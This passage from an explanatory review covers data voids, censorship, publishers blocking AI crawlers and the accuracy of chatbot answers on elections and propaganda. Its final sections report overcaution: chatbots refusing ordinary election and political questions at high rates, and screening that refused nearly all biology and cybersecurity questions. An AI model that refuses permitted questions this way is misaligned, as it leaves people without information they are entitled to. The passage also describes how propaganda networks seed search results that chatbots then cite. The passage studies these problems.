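NPR and Alyukov et al. asked their questions only in English, the language with the most fact checks. The Pravda network also publishes in languages with far fewer fact checks, including Irish and Finnish. Sadeghi points to tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research centre in which chatbots were especially likely to cite the network in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. In a NewsGuard test of seven languages in January 2025, chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish.

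These results suggest that the 5% and 7% rates may be too low for people who ask in languages other than English. They also fit the data-void explanation well, since the network also publishes in English but seems to have more success where it has less competition. There is little more recent evidence. *SWARM* (2026), a multilingual collection of search results labelled by hand for Russian propaganda, cites earlier research showing that pro-Kremlin operations have used data voids to push their own sites up the rankings. However, it covers search results, not what chatbots do with them.

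Some developers already treat grooming as a threat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training text, partly because of the Pravda network and NewsGuard's 33% figure. The filter is a sensible precaution against the model learning false claims in training, but it does not stop a model connected to a search engine from repeating false claims it finds there, for example when someone asks about laboratories in Armenia.

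## Sources that are censored, blocked or missing in a language

Hardly any journalists had looked into the supposed laboratories in Armenia, so a chatbot had little reliable material to find. In other cases, reporting exists but never reaches the model. A government may have censored it, the publisher may have blocked AI companies' crawlers, or it may exist only in another language or in a form that a search can't retrieve.

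### Chinese models on Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the subjects from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked nearly all the models every question in 100 separate conversations.

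When the questions were in Chinese, no American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Among the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused 10%, Ernie Bot 32%, DeepSeek about 36% and BaiChuan 60%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

The difference in accuracy was less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. The share of completely inaccurate answers ranged from 8% to 22% among the Chinese models and from 6% to 10% among the GPT models. DeepSeek's 22% was well above the GPT models' range, but the two ranges overlap, and the automatic marking agreed with human judges only 83% of the time.

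Some of these answers disputed the question's premise. One model replied that no official information in China showed Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist. Others avoided the subject, as when a model described how the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites. Still others were made up, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as "a Japanese scientist" known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

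That last answer could be an ordinary confabulation. Pan and Xu acknowledge that a completely inaccurate answer may come from sparse training data as well as from a filter. Some of the refusals they counted may also be abstentions, because they detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", and their list included "I do not know". *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, has the same problem. Some replies counted as refusals only because the model said it didn't know the person.

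That study sorts refusals into error messages, canned replies and refusals that the model writes itself. An error message or canned reply suggests a filter around the model, whereas a refusal in the model's own words may come from its training. Ernie Bot has an obvious filter. Certain questions trigger a suggestion to change the topic, and then the earlier conversation disappears.

### Rules or missing text

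Chinese censorship can affect a Chinese model in two ways. Decades of deletions have left gaps in the Chinese text it learns from, and its developers must stop it from saying certain things. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and, if they could influence public opinion, to pass a security assessment before release. The same rules apply to training data, so the two causes overlap. According to the regulator, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources during a 2025 campaign.

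Pan and Xu tried to separate them with three comparisons:

- **Language.** If gaps in Chinese text were the whole cause, the models should refuse far less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.
- **Sensitivity.** On 30 less sensitive questions, whose subjects the Chinese search engine Baidu covers, the gap between the two groups shrank a great deal.
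- **Date.** ChatGLM, the one Chinese model from before the rules took effect, refused least.

The language comparison is the most useful of these, although a gap in a model's Chinese training text could also affect its English answers. The sensitivity comparison is weaker evidence than Pan and Xu suggest. Censors delete text about sensitive subjects in particular, so missing training data would produce the same pattern as regulation. The comparison does count against explanations such as weaker technology or different customers, which should affect all subjects alike. The comparison by date uses a single model, which also had academic origins. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation causes refusals.

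In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests and changed only the setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused more often when a request would help people organise than when it only expressed an opinion, even if the activity was peaceful and supported the government.

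Missing text is a poor explanation for this. A model trained in China has surely read more about China than about an invented country, and the same task shouldn't require more knowledge when it concerns China. The result therefore suggests that someone added a restriction, either directly or through the examples used in later training, though it doesn't prove that the law was the reason. Liu and colleagues also found that the overall gap between Chinese and American models depends on which models are included, as the spread from 10% to 60% among Pan and Xu's four models suggests.

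A filter in a company's service affects only that service's users, but a restriction in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is present in every copy of the model. Liu and colleagues could not separate the two, but they found the China gap in models that anyone can download and run, which suggests that at least part of it is in the weights.

A filter can also block harmless questions. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rocks nearby carry inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. A tourist who got the same refusal would have no reason to suspect censorship.

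### State media in American training data

American models are better suited to studying the effect of training data, because Chinese regulators don't control what their developers add later. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for news articles that the Chinese authorities had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, shared long passages with these articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

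Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied the rest, so a developer who removed every official site would still train on most of this text.

Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it could produce the next ten. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, so their training data probably contained these phrases.

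To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave versions of an open model, Llama 2, extra pretraining. One version was trained on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, and a third on random Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first version's answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The other two sets of text also made answers more favourable overall, but less so.

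This experiment gives direct evidence of cause and effect, at least for a small model. Waight and colleagues added state-approved text, but they did not test what happens when critical text is missing, which is the other half of what censors do. They also measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were true.

Their evidence on commercial models is less direct. They asked the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and had research assistants choose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. For GPT-3.5, the assistants picked the answer to the question in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. Other commercial models showed a similar tilt when a language model judged the answers, and the tilt persisted with real users' questions.

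Waight and colleagues then compared 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and people in such countries may also write about their governments differently for other reasons. The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers repeated the memory test and both language comparisons on newer models and got similar results.

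Together, these studies suggest that added restrictions explain most refusals by Chinese models, while training data better explains the tilt in American ones. Both presumably affect Chinese models, but no one has measured how much each contributes to their false answers.

### Publishers that block AI crawlers

Publishers in free countries also keep text from models, usually with a file called robots.txt. Website owners have used these files since 1994 to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. Each rule names a crawler and lists the addresses that are off limits to it, so a newspaper can admit Google's search crawler but close the whole site to OpenAI's GPTBot. A crawler can ignore the file, though the major AI crawlers generally comply. Some sites also refuse to send pages to any crawler that identifies itself as an AI company's.

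*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, classified using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Archived copies show that the share of reputable sites excluding an AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites doing so stayed below 10%.

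The sites in this study show how blocking can tilt what a model sees. Reputable sites outnumber misinformation sites by nearly five to one. Slightly more than half of the reputable sites exclude GPTBot, and fewer than 5% of the others do. If GPTBot obeys, about 1,700 reputable sites and 675 misinformation sites remain, which is two and a half to one. (These proportions describe the researchers' list, not the web.)

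Blocking AI crawlers may make little difference on a subject that hundreds of outlets cover, because the sites that remain open report much the same facts. It can matter more on an obscure subject, where one site may be the only reliable source. Suppose a local newspaper exposes the seller of Ulvexa but blocks AI crawlers. A person using an ordinary search engine could still find the article, but a chatbot that depends on those crawlers might find only the seller's page.

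Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured access to websites, not the answers models give. A site's articles may still reach a model through a licence, copies on other sites, or text a developer collected before the site blocked crawlers. Developers use different crawlers to collect training text and to fetch pages during a search, so a site can block one and allow the other. Many reputable sites block both, and between 40% and 50% block ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question.

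Some evidence suggests that publishers blocking crawlers has changed the training text itself. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched a large collection of web text called FineWeb for pages from state media. They count both editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and government-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, as state media. Among English state-media pages, the controlled outlets' share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump, from about 60%, began in late 2024. The number of pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling.

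The 93% is less alarming given that state media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. Multiplied together, these shares imply that pages from controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, while those from independent outlets fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The main change was therefore that the public broadcasters almost disappeared. The shares also depend on how the outlets are classified. With classifications from 2022 instead of 2025, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages would have risen from 33% to 82%.

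### Google's AI Overviews

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), by Riley Grossman and colleagues at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, compared the links in Google's AI Overviews with the ordinary links below them in more than 14,000 search results and found almost no overlap. Reliable sites that had opted out of training Google's Gemini models tended to appear less often in the overviews, or not at all. Grossman names Nature and The New York Times as publishers that took this risk.

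Grossman says the reasons for this are unclear. The sites that opted out of training are still in Google's ordinary index, which the overviews draw on. Google may treat these sites differently even so, or the overviews may favour smaller, more specialised sites for some other reason, in which case large publishers would be rare in the overviews whether they opted out or not.

One error described in the study was unrelated to blocking. Before Jake Paul boxed Anthony Joshua, an overview reported that Paul had won by unanimous decision. Joshua later won by knockout. No publisher could have supplied the result in advance, so the correct response was that the fight hadn't happened yet.

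Publishers have financial reasons for blocking AI companies. A reader who is satisfied with a summary doesn't click on the article, and some publishers have blamed lost traffic for newsroom job cuts. They also object to AI companies using their work without paying. Blocking access gives publishers something to bargain with, but Grossman thinks AI companies have the stronger position. They can threaten to keep taking the text for free while a publisher fights a long court case. Google denies that it takes away publishers' traffic and says the visitors it sends are more engaged. It also licenses news from the Associated Press, so a licensing deal can end a shortage caused by blocking.

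### Languages with few pages

In a language with little online text, a few outlets can supply a large part of a model's training text. Li and colleagues found that state media makes up 17.8% of pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen, 7.8% in Belarusian and 6.8% in Khmer. Most of these pages come from controlled outlets. The share is 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, because those languages have so much other material.

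State media makes up 6.8% of pages in Māori and 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters, so a small language doesn't have to depend on a government's version of events. A Uyghur-language outlet labeled "controlled" isn't necessarily Chinese. The label now includes Radio Free Asia, because the US agency that runs it lost its independent rating in 2025.

Li and colleagues also tested retrieval by giving models a country's state media to read before they answered questions about disputed territories. The answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments write for foreign readers. The researchers didn't vary how many other sources were available, so the test can't show whether scarcity made the effect stronger.

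### Election questions in English and Spanish

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested how well chatbots answer questions about voting. The researchers chose ten US states, many with complicated or recently changed election rules. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether one can vote by mail, and five that assumed something false or misleading. In June 2026 they put every question to six models that could search the web, once in English and once in Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses.

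On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. The table gives the share for each model. The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are calculated from other published results.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | about 63% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
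| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

About 10 points of the 16-point gap between English and Spanish came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers was 12% in English and 18% in Spanish.

A lack of Spanish sources is probably not the main cause of the errors in Spanish answers, because each model cited much the same mix of sources in both languages, and a model can read an official page in English and answer in Spanish. Translation caused some of the errors, for example when models confused polling places with county election offices.

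Another likely cause is that the models searched less often in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues think an answer without citations usually meant that the model hadn't searched. Only a third of these answers were complete overall, and less than a tenth of those in Spanish. On the questions with false assumptions, about 3% of English responses had no links, compared with one in six Spanish responses. If the ordinary questions followed the same pattern, this difference alone could explain nearly half of the 16-point gap.

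The language gap almost disappeared on the questions with false assumptions. The models rejected the false claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones. Fact-checkers had covered many of these claims at length, which surely helped. The standard was also easier to meet, because a model only had to reject the claim, not list every deadline and exception. Models did worse on vaguer subjects that are harder to fact-check. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's postal votes) in North Carolina.

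Spanish is one of the largest languages on the web, so this is weak evidence about languages like Uyghur or Khmer. But it shows that a model can give worse answers in a language for reasons other than a lack of sources.

### Old rules and missing updates

The results for individual states give better evidence of scarcity. Every model should do badly on the same questions if good information is hard to find, but the better models should answer them correctly if it is easy to find. In Arizona, even the best model gave accurate and complete answers only 70% of the time, and the scores were fairly close together. Scores ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that Arizona lacked easy-to-find, up-to-date information, whereas the errors in the other two states had more to do with the models.

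One Arizona question was about how long voters have to resolve a problem with the signature on their ballot. Five of the six models gave the old deadline of five business days after the election, which a temporary law had changed to five calendar days for 2026. Pages with the old rule probably outnumbered those with the new one, which would make this a data void in the wider sense. It wasn't a complete void, because the law was on the legislature's website and Gemini avoided the mistake. De la Fuente and colleagues did not count the pages and asked each question only once in each language, so their explanation for the error is plausible but unproven.

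They recommend that election officials remove or clearly mark old pages and PDFs, and make current ones easy for crawlers to read. That would help with rules like Arizona's, but it wouldn't do much to reduce differences between chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on another study, which tested seven chatbots in October 2026. Across all seven, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT one in ten, although both could have found the same official pages.

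### Voter guides for every county

Before the same elections, The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) checked whether more than 3,000 of these guides named the right congressional district, which determines who is on the ballot for the House of Representatives.

The voter guides named no district in 48% of cases, and 22% of those that did name one named the wrong district. About 11% of all guides therefore sent voters to the wrong race, while 41% named the right district. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, presents the 48% as an error rate, but a missing district is closer to an unhelpful abstention. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode made the fewest errors mainly because they usually gave no district.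 Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one address in five.

Scarcity is a likely cause of some of these errors. States have official tools that tell voters what will be on their ballot, but voters have to enter an address. There may be no ordinary page about a particular address for a search engine to index. The information is public, but a chatbot can't easily retrieve it without using the tool itself.

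Other websites fill this gap, many of them apparently written by AI. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited myvotega.com and repeated its mistake of putting the county in the wrong district. The site's owner described it as a small test site run by "just a guy with a laptop", and was surprised that ChatGPT had used it. He was not trying to deceive anyone, and has since corrected the mistake.

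Other errors can't be due to a shortage of sources. ChatGPT listed a 2026 US Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year. Senate seats come up on a fixed six-year schedule, and many pages explain which ones are due. In Wyoming, the candidates' names were easy to find, but Claude presented people running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction as opponents in the Senate race.

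OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information, to improve their chatbots' answers. These partnerships did not prevent significant errors in the Post's test. But Anthropic had announced its partnership only recently, and Schaul and Duncan don't report how often either chatbot used the official information when it wrote a guide.

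## What people believe after searching or asking

A voter whose chatbot names the wrong district may believe the answer, doubt it or check an official site. Tests that score only the chatbot's answer can't show which happens, so researchers have to ask people what they believe. They did this first for ordinary search engines. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) describes five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021.

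The researchers picked the most popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites. Participants rated each article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine, in most cases within three days of publication. Fact-checking organisations had rarely covered articles this new, so the researchers hired six professional fact-checkers and took their most common rating as the correct one. The table shows how much searching raised the share of ratings that called an article true, in percentage points.

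| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people, before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (may be chance) |
| 3 | As in 2, with the same articles months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (may be chance) |
| 5 | Separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15 |

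In the first four experiments, roughly a third of participants believed the false articles without searching. Searching raised that share by six to seven percentage points, or about a fifth. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed to "false".

Experiments 2 to 4 had no group that reconsidered an article without searching, so reconsidering may explain part of the change in belief. Experiments 1 and 5 don't have this problem, but in both, searching raised belief in true articles more than in false ones. Searching seems to have increased people's willingness to believe whatever they looked up more than it reduced their ability to tell true from false. The effect on true articles was also larger when they came from low-quality sites, perhaps because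 most participants already believed the mainstream ones.

The fact-checkers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers kept only articles whose label didn't depend on a single fact-checker, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. In Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*, Joel Breakstone of Stanford points out that searching raised belief more for stories that divided the fact-checkers, so confusing stories may explain some of the result.

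### Search results and search terms

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded each person's Google results. Of those who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one site that NewsGuard rated unreliable, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites.

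This is what one would expect if data voids were responsible, but it doesn't prove that they were. Participants chose their own search terms, and those who got poor results may have been easier to mislead anyway. Aslett and colleagues found that people with weaker digital skills tended to get worse results. The measure of quality is also incomplete. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 30% of the pages in these search results had a NewsGuard score.

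The clearest evidence for data voids is in the search terms. About 9% of queries were the false article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Some of those results were the original article, but excluding it still left a large gap, at 57% against 18%.

One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. When people searched for "engineered famine", 63% of their queries returned an unreliable site, but none did when they searched for "famine" without "engineered". Reliable pages about famine existed, so the data void was specific to the phrase, like the one for "black on white crime".

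Elsweiler and colleagues reanalysed these searches and found that people who recognised a false article had made more queries (1.8 on average, against 1.5) and borrowed fewer words from the headline. Later queries also tended to return better sites. But when the researchers added search tips to an interface, the tips had little effect on what people did.

Searching doesn't always make people more likely to believe misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a study of 104 people, those who had watched misleading videos found them less credible after searching the internet. The effect of searching may depend on whether good information about a claim is available, but the passage of time doesn't guarantee that it will be. In Aslett and colleagues' third experiment, searching raised belief in false articles even months after they were published.

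### Google against Perplexity

In *From Search Engines to Answer Engines*, researchers at the same New York University centre then asked whether an AI tool would do better. Kylan Rutherford, one of the researchers, describes the paper in Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*. The team gave people recent articles to evaluate with either Google or Perplexity. They chose recent articles because reliable coverage would be thin, and Perplexity because the free version of ChatGPT couldn't yet search the web when the experiment began.

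Google and Perplexity both raised belief in false claims when there was a data void, but Perplexity raised it much less. Among people who used Perplexity effectively, the rise was close to zero. Participants also reached the right answer more often with Perplexity than with Google.

Rutherford gives no figures for these differences in the interview and doesn't explain what counted as effective use. People who use a tool well may also judge news well, so the near-zero result doesn't mean that better habits would protect everyone. Some participants used the tools instead of reading the article, and he thinks many false stories look implausible to anyone who reads them through.

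Many people in the Perplexity group also checked their answers on Google, so the experiment partly compared Google with a combination of the two. The result understates Perplexity's advantage if using Google made those people more likely to believe the false claim, and overstates it if using Google helped them reject the claim.

Rutherford adds that Google long avoided showing AI summaries for data voids and topics prone to misinformation, and that this policy is changing. Other evidence fits his account. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran more than 11,000 queries and got an AI summary for 51% of health questions but only 1% of those mentioning COVID-19. When NPR ran a test in July 2026, Google showed summaries for nearly every question about foreign propaganda.

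Chatbots and search engines improved people's knowledge of political issues about equally. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in total, in which both strengthened belief in true statements and weakened belief in false ones. The UK's AI Security Institute finds little evidence that chatbots leave people less informed. But political issues usually have plenty of coverage, so these trials provide little evidence about data voids.

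A model can also lower false belief while a story is still developing. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people who suspected a hidden plot behind a recent assassination attempt discussed it with Gemini 1.5 Pro for at least five rounds. Unlike a parent who asks about Ulvexa, they had a conversation designed to counter conspiracy beliefs, and major news organisations had already published reliable facts about the event.

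### A friendly manner

A chatbot's conversational style also affects whether people believe it. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person picked a question from a list and got a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

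People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar suggest that people normally assume machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements, and that a chatty style keeps this assumption from coming to mind.

The researchers also varied the help people had in checking the answer. One group had none, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third had to click a verification button before continuing, and a fourth could click one if they wished. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that the icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of the people given the choice clicked it.

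The people who chose to click may have been suspicious already. The compulsory button is a fairer test, but McVerry doesn't give its results separately. A verification button also needs reliable sources to check against. Doctors have written a lot about chemotherapy, but a tool looking for a page to support the age limit for Ulvexa would find the seller's page.

### The argument about lost warning signs

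Guerra and colleagues argue that a data void is more dangerous in a chatbot than in a search engine, because the written answer hides warning signs that a page of links would show. They didn't test this on people. The argument holds only if the page of links looks suspicious, people notice and become more careful, and the written answer removes those signs without giving an equally useful warning.

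Search results for an invented product like Ulvexa may well look suspicious, but false news is harder to spot from search results. Low-quality sites often copy each other's stories, so a searcher may find several pages that resemble news and agree with each other, which looks more like confirmation than a shortage of reliable sources.

There is little evidence that most people treat a page of poor search results as a warning. In Aslett and colleagues' fifth experiment, belief in false articles rose among people whose results included unreliable sites. It should have fallen if those results had put them on guard. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,196 people, in which a false result on the page didn't make people trust the accurate results less. People seem to judge results one at a time,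 but the page as a whole would warn them only if they noticed what its results had in common.

There is better evidence that written answers remove signs of doubt. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search queries to GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search, and compared its answers with Google's AI Overviews. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% in the overviews. Hedging is less necessary when the search results contain the answer, so on ordinary questions this may be an improvement. In a data void, the same reduction in hedging would make the seller's claims sound more certain than they should.

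AI answers still link to their sources, but people rarely open them. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which users clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. Li and Aral showed 4,927 Americans answers to nine questions about public affairs and found that adding references increased trust, even when the references were invalid. A link to the seller's site could therefore make a parent more confident in the answer about Ulvexa, even if the parent never opens it.

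When Li and Aral presented identical text as either AI-generated or ordinary search results, participants trusted the AI version less. This scepticism may partly offset the loss of warning signs, although participants who trusted AI more also spent less time examining its answers.

### When the model gives the warning

A good model can point out problems that readers would have to find for themselves in a list of links. In their test, NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, and it replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told Huo that chatbots had also found him a rebuttal that existed only in Turkish. Few English speakers would have found it on their own.

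But models often don't give such warnings. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, only about 27% of the answers that drew on a planted page included one. A warning can also come too late, as it did in Meta AI's answer about wounded Ukrainian soldiers. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion, doubts that a caveat helps much after the false claim has been repeated so often.

Specific warnings seem to work better than general ones. Liao and Sundar's icon, a general warning that the information might be wrong, did not lower trust. Li and Aral lowered trust by colouring the passages in which the model had low confidence. In experiments by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), people relied too heavily on AI search when it was wrong, and colour-coded highlighting helped them spot the errors. These studies also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

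Warnings also have drawbacks. In Li and Aral's experiment, trust fell even when the colours also marked passages where the model's confidence was high. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning banners on search results may backfire. If a chatbot warned about every answer, the warnings would not help the parent tell which answers were unreliable.

The available comparisons don't show that written answers are generally more dangerous than search results in a data void. Perplexity misled people less than Google did in Rutherford's experiment, and chatbots challenged propaganda more reliably than search engines did in NPR's. But the AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them, so written answers may still be more dangerous in some products. They may also be more dangerous for skilled searchers, who would have noticed from the search results that no pharmacy or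 health agency mentioned Ulvexa. Losing that clue matters very little to someone who would have clicked on the first link.

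## When refusals leave one model as the only source

Suppose the parent first asks a chatbot whose owner forbids advice on children's supplements. It declines, so the parent tries another, which answers with the seller's claims about Ulvexa. This suggests an argument against refusing, with four premises:

- Other sources decline to answer the question, or the user can't reach them.
- People who still need an answer turn to a model that gives one.
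- That model's answers are less reliable on such topics.
- The user has nothing to check them against.

If all four premises hold, a cautious company could leave people worse informed by refusing to answer, even if its own chatbot never gives a false answer. No study seems to have tested the whole argument, and the evidence on each premise comes from different topics and years.

### Which questions chatbots refuse

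The best-documented refusals concern politics. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared how ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (now Gemini) responded to questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English about Vladimir Putin's government, the Russian opposition, and American and Ukrainian politicians. Bard consistently refused questions about Putin in Russian, even when the answer was available through Google Search.

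Bard's refusals generally matched the Russian authorities' censorship guidelines, according to leaked data from the search company Yandex. That doesn't prove Google meant to follow the guidelines, since a company that only wanted to avoid political errors might block many of the same topics. But Bard, which could refuse to answer a Russian speaker's questions about Putin, was also more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about the Russian government's opponents, such as Alexei Navalny.

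Alyukov and colleagues cite this work when they write that some data voids may be artificial. A search would still have found reliable pages, so Bard's refusals didn't create a data void in the sense used here, but they would have had much the same effect on someone who relied on Bard alone.

During the 2024 elections to the European Parliament and the US presidency, whether voters got an answer depended on the chatbot and the language. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) found in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* that Gemini answered only 2% of their election questions. ChatGPT answered most of them but made mistakes, such as claiming that no EU country makes voting in these elections compulsory, when Belgium, for example, does. Microsoft's Copilot blocked 93% of English questions about the European election but only 23% of the same questions in Greek. For the US election, its block rate ranged from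 96% in English to 20% in German.

When the researchers tested Copilot again three months later, it blocked only about 30% of the English questions. They discovered the change by chance.

Political refusals now seem less common. According to *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), most developers discourage certain political answers instead of making their models refuse outright. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* distinguishes outright refusals from answers that omit or play down important facts. Omissions may be worse in one respect, because people who get a refusal at least know they have to look elsewhere.

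The reason a model gives for refusing can also mislead. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat passages about social issues. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the passage, compared with 5% of GPT-5's, which cited content policy more often. Some refusals were easy to mistake for abstentions because they claimed that the model couldn't verify recent facts, although it could repeat many other passages about recent events.

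### Claude Fable 5 and its substitute

In 2026, at least one leading model often refused questions about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic used separate programs to screen each question before it reached Claude Fable 5, and these programs flagged questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis, whose tests cover more subjects, found that the screening affected about 8% of tasks.

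In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, automatically answered the flagged questions instead. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they switched on this fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93% accuracy with the fallback and 56% when it counted refusals as failures. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of all the questions after Fable 5 refused them.

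So a refusal doesn't always send people to a bad source, since here the company that refused also supplied a good substitute. But these were exam questions with known answers, so the result doesn't show how either model would handle a patient's question or a data void. Anthropic has released newer versions of Fable since then, and it can change the screening at any time.

There is much less evidence on how often current chatbots refuse ordinary questions about medicines, drugs, or sexual and reproductive health. This gap is serious because people might well need answers on these subjects urgently and be reluctant to ask someone they know.

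### Whether people switch after a refusal

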